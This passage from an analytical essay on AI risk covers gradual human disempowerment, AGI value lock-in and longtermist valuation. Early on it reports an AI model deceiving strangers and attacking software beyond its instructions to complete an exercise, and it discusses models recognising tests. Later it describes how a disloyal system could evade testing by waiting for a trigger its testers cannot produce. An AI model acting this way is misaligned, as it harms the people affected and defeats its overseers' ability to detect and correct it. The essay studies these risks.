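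Better training might prevent much of this behavior. The explicit order not to attack stopped most of the replayed attacks, so developers could make such limits standard and train models to follow them on long tasks. They could also stop rewarding success achieved through deception, though the deception is hard to detect. An automatic check can confirm that an agent captured the flag, but not that it treated everyone honestly along the way. AI has improved fastest at tasks that can be checked automatically, which may be why a model can become very good at finishing a task before it becomes good at judging when to give up.

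Tests can't yet establish whether such training has worked. As UK AISI explains, finding out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is much harder than finding out what it can do. An AGI would presumably be better than today's models at recognising a test, so its good results would be weaker evidence that it is safe. A model may also suspect that real work is a simulation, as OpenAI found in 0.76% of its internal use. An agent that excuses misbehaviour for that reason is dangerous because its actions have real effects.

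The incident is weaker evidence for the disaster in *AI 2027*, where the AI has goals of its own and hides them. Mythos 5 lied to strangers to finish an exercise that the institute had set, and Järviniemi and colleagues found no sign that it had any other goal. The specialists in the MIT study rated dangerous capabilities the most likely source of catastrophe by 2030, and they did not need to assume that an AI would rebel. An agent that will do anything to complete its task is a limited danger in a three-day exercise, but if its task is to keep a company ahead of its rivals for ten years, it has a reason to deceive the people who might stop it.

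## Loss of human influence without any malfunction

People could also lose control of their societies even if every AI system does what its users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which AI gradually takes over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence over all three. This could happen without anyone wanting it, as with the law firms that each stop hiring trainees, but it would affect a whole civilisation.

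### The argument

The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work, attention and consent.
2. AI can replace people in each of these roles.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people and punishes those who don't.
4. When people lose influence in one of the three areas, they find it harder to defend their influence in the other two.
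5. So people could lose most of their influence over all three, perhaps permanently.

The first premise, and the least familiar, is that people influence their societies by being needed. They also steer them on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may give them even more influence. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so a company that ignored what people want would have few workers or customers. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. The protection is cruder in culture, where a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. This has limited the damage such beliefs can do.

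Nobody has seen an economy or a state run without people, so it's hard to know how much the benefits we get from them depend on their needing us.

The second premise assumes something close to AGI, which, unlike the calculator, could also do the jobs that displaced people move to. But replacement can begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use chatbots, argues that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team could win because it is faster, even if the AI shifts its work away from what its human members value. A person would still sign the work.

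CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the third premise with a hammer factory. The owner likes his staff and wants to keep them. Then a rival buys robots that make cheaper hammers, and since most customers care only about price, the owner must buy robots too or close. For a government, the rival might be another country's army. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. People also stop training for work they expect AI to do, and the resulting shortage of skilled staff gives employers another reason to buy AI. The young mathematicians who doubt they will stay in their field may be an early example.

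As for the fourth premise, tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same with far more money. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes or labor.

The loss could be mild or severe. In the mild version, people are richer than today but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

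Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on either version. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is much higher than the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, which was 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by any route.

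### Why no system has to disobey

A hypothetical town council asks an AI system to plan its bus routes and chooses one of the three good plans it offers. The council then uses the system for school places, and later for the budget, and each plan is better than the ones its staff used to write. Ten years later, nobody in the town hall can plan a bus route. The councillors still vote on everything, but only on the options the system gives them.

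AI can influence a decision by controlling which options people see. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, calls this "agenda control" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI can also push people out of a decision altogether, or in effect become a member of the group that makes it. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out. He also warns that there may be no clear moment at which people lose their ability to decide.

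A safety test of the council's system would find nothing wrong, because the system's actions match its instructions. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software, by contrast, investigators could compare its actions with its instructions and find a violation. Obedient AI can even make an existing problem worse, as it would if it helped a cigarette company sell more cigarettes.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. An economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and it can become less aligned even while every AI system in it works as intended. Detecting this requires monitoring the institutions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise governments and organisations to track how many people remain in the groups that make decisions, and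 to check whether they could put people back in charge. The town council could easily run the second check by switching the system off for a month and seeing whether it could still produce a bus timetable.

### A state that needs its taxpayers less

This example, which uses an invented country and figures, shows how a government's incentives could change. Velmar's government spends 100 billion crowns a year and taxes wages at 35%. In 2030, most of its revenue comes from that tax. By 2045, AI does most of the work, and most of the revenue comes from five AI firms of equal size.

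| Billions of crowns | 2030 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 70 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 5 | 75 |
| Other revenue | 25 | 15 |
| Extra tax from a training scheme that costs 1 billion | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Tax lost if half the workforce strikes for a month | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Tax lost if one of the five AI firms leaves | 1 | 15 |

In 2030 the training scheme raises wages by 4 billion, so the government gets back

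0.35 × 4 = 1.4 billion.

At first, even a finance minister who cared only about revenue would pay for the education scheme. By 2045, however, employers have little use for trained people. The same scheme then raises wages by only 0.5 billion and revenue by less than 0.2 billion, so it survives only if voters or ministers value education for its own sake.

The government's reasons to consult people change too. In 2030, a month-long strike by half the workforce costs 2.9 billion in lost tax and stops trains and hospitals. In 2045, it costs 0.4 billion and may stop very little, but the government loses 15 billion if one AI firm moves abroad. Ministers planning a new law now have a strong reason to consult that firm first and much less reason to consult the unions. Velmar still holds elections, and nobody has lost a legal right.

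The closest real-world comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit told CBS News that these tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. These two countries illustrate the milder kind of disempowerment better than the severe kind.

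The example assumes that governments respond mainly to their sources of revenue, which is debatable. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He points to the many Americans who pay no income tax, and thinks that whatever influence ordinary people have comes from what they could do if ignored, such as strike, rebel or vote. Retired people support his point, since they earn no wages and politicians still court them eagerly. Norway supports it too, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and its army. Velmar in 2045 might not, and its people would then have lost the power to strike as well as their importance as taxpayers, and would depend almost entirely on their votes for influence.

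### Property, votes and AI advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own the companies, land and machines. Unless the law let AI systems own property, all the income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Those people would still be the customers for films, news and companionship, so AI would have to make things they like.

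Davidson expects power to end up with a few people instead, because only a small fraction of people own much capital and the heads of leading governments and AI companies would keep control of those institutions. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. British officials also collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends them. But kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which suggests that the people at the top would notice and fight back. Davidson's argument is more convincing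 on this point. It offers little reassurance to people who own no shares, though, because the first four premises can hold for them whether power goes to machines or to a few hundred owners.

Votes protect more people than property does. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a permanent underclass is untenable as long as democracy survives. If AI caused most voters economic pain, the government would have to respond, and American voters in both parties already dislike AI. But he worries that democracy might not survive. An official told to go after the government's opponents can leak a document or resign, whereas an AI system in the same job would do neither. Courts and legislatures have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

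Davidson thinks AI could help people defend their interests. A truthful AI adviser, far cleverer than any lawyer, could warn anyone, including a president, when a decision would take away their influence. He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it would be good depends partly on values. The town with the excellent buses has lost a great deal if self-government matters for its own sake, but nothing if only good decisions matter.

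Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal AI advisers would not be enough to preserve people's influence, because companies and governments would have AI too and could afford better systems. Today companies rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. A person with a cheap AI system who sues a company with the best one will probably lose. The company's systems would also work towards a single goal, while millions of personal advisers would represent people who want different things. Kulveit still wants people to have such advisers, but thinks people also need a state that aims to protect their power.

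This reply is convincing about ordinary citizens, but it doesn't explain why presidents and chief executives, who would have the best advisers, would let control slip away. Davidson himself suggests one possible answer, that people might come to prefer AI that plays down the danger.

### Would people notice and resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument includes only the processes that make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe at length how companies, governments and audiences push one another towards AI, but in their scenario society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked strikes, laws and political movements, and Jedlička expects AI to do the same, perhaps before AGI exists, because people react to what they think is coming. He calls such a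 sudden social upheaval a "social singularity". Merton's example of Marx and the unions shows how a forecast can provoke this kind of reaction.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to resist the loss of human influence, including human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because each one means giving up something valuable, which creates a reason to evade it. A country that limits AI when others don't may also fall behind them.

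Timing is a more serious problem for the hope that people will respond as trouble appears. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would have the least reason to resist while their pay was rising, which is also when they would have the most power to do so. The employment figures so far wouldn't alarm most voters either.

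Jedlička is right that the scenario needs more conflict. His objection weakens the fourth premise most, because the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread resistance as well as pressure. Angry voters can push governments to regulate companies, and a popular film can turn people against a product. But he doesn't show that resistance would win, and a violent struggle over AI could leave most people with less say.

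### What experts expect for 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts about the balance of power in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% expect AI to give "nonstate actors" more leverage over states. Almost 70% think AI companies will gain the most of any such group.

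If the same people answered both questions, between about 45% and 70% expected power to shift away from states and also expected AI companies to gain the most. The 75% figure can't be read as the share who expect power to move from states to AI companies, because respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had instructions to count civil society groups, armed groups and criminal networks as well as firms. People who expected no overall shift from states were also asked which group would gain most.

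The sample is also narrow. Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR recruited mainly among its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses between April and June 2026, but only 237 people completed every section. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Answers differed by age on at least one question. Overall, 46% of respondents expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay in a few hands, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64.

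The survey bears most directly on the fourth premise, since companies with more leverage over governments can better resist rules that protect people. Respondents listed regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agencies that oversee them, among their main concerns. Only 5% expected courts, regulators and similar institutions to keep up with AI, which counts against the hope that these institutions will adapt in time. But more than 70% thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent international rules, though a slow loss of influence might never cause such an accident. The survey results also don't help decide between Kulveit's forecast and Davidson's, because a company that gains power over a government may still be run by people.

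For Elon University's *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) invited more than 2,000 technology experts to predict how AI would affect twelve human traits, and 301 answered at least one question. The sample wasn't random, and the people most worried about AI may have been the most willing to reply. The experts replied between December 2024 and February 2025, before most of the recent progress in AI.

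| Trait in 2035 | Mostly negative change | Mostly positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness and ability to think deeply | 50% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% | 12% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists on nine of the twelve traits, though they were never more than half of respondents. The Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack was pessimistic about deep thinking because, he said, most people dislike mental effort and AI will make it easy to avoid. Many respondents feared that people would choose a perfectly attentive machine over a friend or partner who sometimes needs attention in return.

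The answers about relationships are relevant to the second premise because they concern whether AI can replace people in one another's lives. The answers about thinking and independence are relevant to the fourth, since people who have lost the habit of thinking hard will find it more difficult to notice what they are losing and to organise against it. Neither set is evidence about whether companies and governments will stop needing people.

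More respondents expected decision-making and problem-solving to improve than to decline, even though they expected people to become less able to act independently. Both can happen at once, as with the councillors who choose better bus routes with the AI planner than they used to but couldn't plan a route without it.

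## How AGI could make values and institutions last

A town that has forgotten how to plan its bus routes can relearn the skill if enough people want that and have the power to insist on it. Even the worst tyrannies have eventually ended. But in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same aims for millions of years.

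Karnofsky had already suggested that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he called his account of this "pretty hand-wavy". For support he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which review the arguments on whether an AGI with stable goals could make those goals permanent. The 2022 paper, whose lead author was Lukas Finnveden, grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel.

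### What the paper claims

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence. Given such AI, they make three claims:

1. People could preserve a detailed record of a wide variety of values without losing any of it.
2. With enough investment, they could build an AGI-run institution that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped it, or until the values themselves required it to stop.
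3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is technically feasible, not what is likely to happen. Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether people would want such an institution, and they don't argue that it would be good. It might preserve democracy or force everyone to revere one religion. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that the necessary technology could take some time to develop after AGI arrives.

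In a comment on *AGI and Lock-in*, Wei Dai doubted that it was worth arguing about whether lock-in is feasible without considering how much value would be lost. He wrote that if the only way to lock in a set of values would waste 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss matters more than whether lock-in is possible. He then partly withdrew the criticism, because feasibility was already clear to him but might not be to others.

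Finnveden and colleagues consider an important feature of the future locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if people are still physically able to change it. For example, a ruler who could abolish censorship at any time, but almost certainly never will, has locked it in. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and is still open to argument.

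### Why past regimes ended

Governments have failed to last for four main reasons, according to Finnveden and colleagues, and AGI could weaken or remove all of them.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders to threaten it. AGI wouldn't create one by itself, though it might help rivals to agree on one. Rival countries often fail to make bargains because they don't trust each other to keep their word later. They could design AI systems whose goal is to enforce the bargain, and give those systems the weapons to do it.

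This argument depends on politics as much as on technology. In a reply under *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But the powers might agree on a joint institution, or defence might become so much easier than attack that each could last on its own.

Ageing and death force every ruler to hand power to someone who may have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks these successions were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AGI systems wouldn't age, and copies kept in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. AGI might also lead to medicine that stops people from ageing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that if Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, every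 member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him.

Technological and social change has often favoured new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Once people have invented every major technology, this source of change disappears. Finnveden and colleagues think it could stop mattering much sooner, because a group that already controls most of the world's AI would be so far ahead that no invention could let a weak rival overtake it.

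AGI would probably speed up technological change long before ending it, so the decades after its arrival could be the least stable in history. Finnveden expects lock-in to become feasible only after the world has become extremely strange. A commenter under *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, concludes that reaching a good state before change slows down is very valuable, because values will also change more slowly after that.

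New technology can also force a regime to choose between its own aims. Suppose a regime wants to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new communication technology makes the people want a different government, the regime has to give up one of these aims.

Coups and other internal rebellions usually need soldiers or police to join them or stand aside, but AGI systems that shared the regime's goal would do neither. A popular uprising against a regime with a loyal AI army would almost certainly fail. MacAskill adds that a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it.

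To last, a regime has to deal with all four causes. If each has a 2% chance of ending it in any year, the total risk is about 8% a year, and the regime lasts 12 or 13 years on average. Removing one cause raises the average to about 17 years, and removing three raises it to only 50. This may help explain why an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. To last a million years on average, a regime would need a total risk of one in a million a year.

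It wouldn't have to reach that level at once. MacAskill describes a government that makes itself secure for ten years, uses them to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it needs 17 stages to pass a million years, and its chance of getting through them all is

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17,

or one in six. It does better if later stages are safer than earlier ones, as MacAskill expects. And a bad regime could do enormous harm in far less time. The founder of Formation Research, in *Here Are The Pathways*, counts anything that stays stable for centuries as lock-in.

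### Keeping a perfect record

Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, for example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in minds instead, either in a digital copy of a human brain or in an AGI that has discussed difficult cases at length with an institution's founders. Later generations could start up this mind and ask it about new issues.

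Storage itself is the easiest part, because several copies can correct one another. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a file and compares them regularly. Each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the institution restores all of them to whatever the majority says. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies go bad together. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three failures is

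10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098.

The majority is wrong in about one check in 100,000. Four or five failures together are so rare that they barely change this figure. Each extra pair of copies makes errors much rarer.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. They would not if they all ran the same software and a flaw in it corrupted every copy in the same way once in 1,000 checks.

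| Copies | Wrong majority if failures are independent | Wrong majority with the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

When the copies share the flaw, going from five to seven barely helps, and a thousand would do no better. The copies also agree unanimously when they are wrong, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

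Independence is a fair assumption for accidental damage to hardware. A commenter called Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, at which a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting that long unaided. With three copies of every bit and a daily majority vote, a petabyte would probably still contain a million errors or more. Five copies would give it about a 99.99% chance of having no errors. He then assumed five copies at each of five separate sites, in case of earthquakes or staff mistakes, which makes 25 copies. Keeping that many copies of all data would be a heavy burden, but an institution would need them only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

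Finnveden and colleagues say that error correction protects against small, independent faults, and they rely on distant backups for larger ones. But distant backups don't protect against a mistake in the design, because every copy contains it.

### Keeping the goal the same

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about the record and outside threats solid, but they are less sure that AGI would keep serving the recorded values, and their whole case depends on its doing so. The AGI has to keep learning in order to apply the record to events that the people who wrote it never imagined. Error correction repairs bits that flip by accident, but it doesn't prevent value drift, in which a system's goals gradually change because of what it learns, even when every computer works perfectly.

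The commenter Jim Buhler asked about an AGI whose goals are completely separate from the rest of its thinking, like a file it consults but never edits. He suggested that lock-in would then be the default, without an elaborate institution to maintain it. Finnveden agreed that most of the paper's discussion of drift would then be irrelevant, since people would only have to protect the file. Finnveden had mostly been imagining AGI whose values, like a person's, consist of many habits and intuitions that new experience might shift.

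He may have conceded too much. A file of goals has to refer to things in the world, such as "democracy" or "harm", and the part of the system that learns determines what those words mean. The paper warns that if an AI's concepts shift, it's unclear what happens to goals defined in terms of them. The file could stay unchanged while the system came to act on it quite differently.

Suppose that in 2045 the founders of a federation instruct an AGI to make sure the federation's decisions are always democratic. By 2245 most of the inhabitants are digital minds that can copy themselves. If one of them makes a thousand copies of itself before an election, does it get a thousand extra votes? The AGI can't find the answer in the founding charter, even though all the stored copies are identical.

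Under Finnveden and colleagues' proposal, the federation would restart the original AGI of 2045, which hasn't had two centuries to drift. Somebody would first have to explain those two centuries to it, and its answer may depend on the explanation. The federation could therefore start a hundred copies and give each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If 95 of them give the same answer, that is good evidence of what the founders' values imply. If they split 55 to 45 according to which argument they heard first, the federation could still adopt the majority's answer as a ruling, but the vote wouldn't show what the founders meant, because they may never have meant anything so precise.

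MacAskill compares this method to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because within a few years of defending the constitution together, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank.

A cautious institution could respond to a split by choosing an option that is certainly not disastrous and no longer putting the question to its AI systems. The federation, for example, might rule that copies get no vote. This approach is stable, but after a few hundred such rulings, the order in which problems arose would have shaped the federation as much as its founders did.

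### Faults that every copy shares

Wei Dai's main objection concerned arguments that mislead every system at once. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and fills its territory with whatever material produces the most pleasure. An AI then finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. Every copy that checks the argument accepts it, because it exploits a flaw in the way all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure.

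This is the shared flaw from the table, but it affects reasoning rather than storage. Claude Mythos 5's excuses for continuing its attack all erred in the same direction, and more copies of the same model would presumably have produced more excuses like these.

Finnveden broadly agreed with Wei Dai. A civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values can repeat its thinking under many conditions and have a wide range of people and AI systems review it. He guessed that an open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably get things right, but that is a hope about how well it would think, and no longer a technical guarantee.

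A civilisation that cares only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative", in Finnveden's words. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. Finnveden thought this was a bad idea, and Wei Dai doubted it would work, because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. The paper's extreme option is to stop technological progress too.

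The claim that AGI could make values and institutions last is most secure for a civilisation that has stopped developing. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that one could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could sacrifice growth and new technology. To outlast the Earth, it would have to develop enough to travel through space. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless aliens interfere. Their evidence for that is much weaker, and they say they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

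Resetting a system often would at least limit how far it could stray, and the institution could test it in thousands of simulated situations before each new task. A disloyal system could still pass these tests, though, by waiting for a signal that its testers can recognise but can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever something unprecedented appears, and tools that let supervisors read the system's thoughts. They acknowledge that treating AI systems this way could be a moral catastrophe if the systems can suffer.

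### Can anyone build such an AGI in the first place?

Michael Plant, another commenter, noticed a tension between two worries about AI. Some people warn that nobody will be able to make AGI do what its developers want, while Finnveden and colleagues warn of what could follow if somebody can. Finnveden replied that his claim was about what people could achieve with enough time. Even Yudkowsky doesn't call the problem impossible in principle, but he fears that people will get only one try at solving it.

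The founders of a lasting institution would also face an easier alignment problem than today's AI companies. Human-level AI would be enough. If they already dominated the world, they could use slow and expensive methods without worrying that a rival would overtake them. Their AGI would only have to share most of their values, since they might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to hundreds between human generations.

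That advantage comes only after somebody has won. Finnveden and colleagues' argument would fail if developers did not align AGI before people used it widely, but this would not be reassuring, because they expect that misaligned AI would then probably end up ruling the world.

### Passing goals to the next system

Experiments on drift have barely begun. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift in agents built on language models over sequences of more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), about the length of a novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little, but the test was too simple to show how easily such a capable model might drift. The goals also came from written instructions, whereas values built in by training matter more for lock-in. The result shows that a 2024 model could mostly keep to its instructions over that length, but not whether an AI system could keep its values for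 a century.

Replacing AI systems adds another difficulty. Even if one AGI never drifts, it may help to build its successor, and the successor may be different. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could guarantee that it will limit its use of AI, points out that reliably steering AI is already difficult and would presumably be even harder across many generations. Suppose a new generation takes over every year and has a 99.9% chance of faithfully inheriting the goals of the one before. The chance that every handover in a thousand years succeeds is

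0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

MacAskill proposes keeping the original AGI and reloading it to check later systems. This helps a great deal with slow drift, because the original would detect the whole difference at once, whereas a long series of tiny changes can go unnoticed if each generation is compared only with its parent. But an AGI from 2045 might understand too little about its distant successor to judge it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either never improving the AI or improving it in small steps, with many slightly weaker systems checking each stronger one, though the second option brings back the long chain of handovers.

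Some researchers don't want goals to stay fixed. In *Metagoals Endowing*, Goertzel (2024) contrasts AGI systems that rewrite their own software but keep their top-level goals with systems whose goals can also evolve within limits. The second kind could correct a mistake its designers made, but somebody has to choose the limits, which would then need the same protection from drift as fixed goals would.

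Permanently fixing an AGI's goals has drawbacks even for people who are sure of their values. Developers usually regard the ability to change an AI's goals as a safeguard against accidents, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that lock-in would probably mean deliberately suppressing that ability. The same methods could protect malicious principles as easily as good ones. If the founders of the 2045 federation forgot to mention the suffering of animals or digital minds, an AGI that nobody could alter might preserve that omission indefinitely.

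## How long the effects of AGI might last

Most of what AGI produces, such as a cure, a fortune or a law about who may use AI, will have no AGI-run institution to protect it and will last only until something ends it. Philosophers have studied how to value such effects, mostly while arguing about longtermism, the view that the best choices today are mainly those with the best effects on the very distant future. Their methods work for effects that last decades as well as for those that last millions of years.

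### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether an action's distant effects still matter given everything that could wipe them out. He imagines an action that puts the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in. The difference ends if the world later loses that state, or would have reached it by then anyway. He calls either event an "exogenous nullifying event".

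The effects of AGI may last less time than they seem to, because the world might have reached the same outcome without it. Suppose AGI invents a malaria vaccine, and the parasite has a 1% chance each year of becoming resistant to it. Without AGI, human researchers would have had a 9% chance each year of inventing an equally good vaccine. The vaccine would work for 100 years on average, but the difference AGI made would last only about ten, since it ends once the parasite becomes resistant or researchers would have invented their own vaccine.

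Now take a benefit worth *v* a year, with the same chance *r* of ending each year. It delivers *v* in the first year, has a 1 − *r* chance of delivering it again in the second, (1 − *r*)² in the third, and so on. Its expected total value is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

The benefit is worth 100 years of *v* if *r* is 1%, and a million years of *v* if *r* is one in a million.

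Nobody knows *r* for the effects of AGI. An economist might be 99% sure that it is 1% a year, and give the remaining 1% to a rate of one in a million. Her expected total is then

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years' worth,

or about 10,100. Roughly 99% of it comes from the case she thinks is very unlikely. If she cuts the probability of that case from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1,100, and she would struggle to find any evidence for one figure over the other.

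The two rates also give similar results at first. Over the first fifty years, the benefit adds up to about 40 years' worth at the 1% rate and 50 at the lower rate. But the longer the benefit lasts, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate. If it still exists after 500 years, the economist should raise her probability for the lower rate from 1% to about 60%. Tarsney notes that uncertainty about *r* therefore works like a rate that falls over time.

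He applied a fuller version of the model to a donor with $1 million. The money would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health in poor countries. By his very cautious estimate, spending it on preventing human extinction would lower the risk of extinction over the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If people stay on Earth and continue to have 6 billion healthy years annually, that reduction is worth 0.00012 healthy years per year, which beats public health only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If people settle other stars, more is at stake as they spread, so *r* need only be below about 1 in 7,400. With less cautious guesses about the donor's effect and about life on Earth, preventing extinction does better even if *r* is 0.6% a year and people never leave the solar system.

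### When a small chance decides

Some people accept the economist's 10,099 because they think the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities. On this view, a 1% chance of a million good years is worth as much as 10,000 good years for certain. They can point out that ignoring a 1% chance of a disaster at a nuclear power station would be reckless, and that any cut-off below which a probability stops counting looks arbitrary.

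But the same reasoning applies to far smaller probabilities. If the economist also gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a rate of one in a trillion, that adds another 1,000 years to the expected total, ten times what she gets from the rate she is almost sure of. She would be planning around something almost certainly false, a problem philosophers call fanaticism, and anyone who could describe a larger possible benefit might change her plans again.

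Tarsney suggests a rough test for this: remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little at a time, until a different option comes out ahead. If the economist's alternative is a benefit worth exactly 1,000 years, removing the top 1% of outcomes is enough to change her choice. For the donor, on pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a combined probability of about one in a billion billion could be enough. Many people who would take the economist's 1% seriously would refuse to base any decision on a probability as small as the donor's.

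Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives for people who maximise expected value, but may depend on a tolerance for fanaticism. It's also unclear how to choose the tiny probabilities involved. One reviewer of his paper thought the chance of some of the more optimistic assumptions about space settlement might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, but acknowledged that his own figures were partly subjective.

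### MacAskill's six mechanisms

How long we should expect AGI's effects to last depends heavily on whether a very low *r* is a remote possibility or a fairly likely one. MacAskill thinks it is fairly likely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, he argues against the common view that the effects of everything short of extinction will "wash out", so that what people do now makes no predictable difference to how good the distant future is. He looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be.

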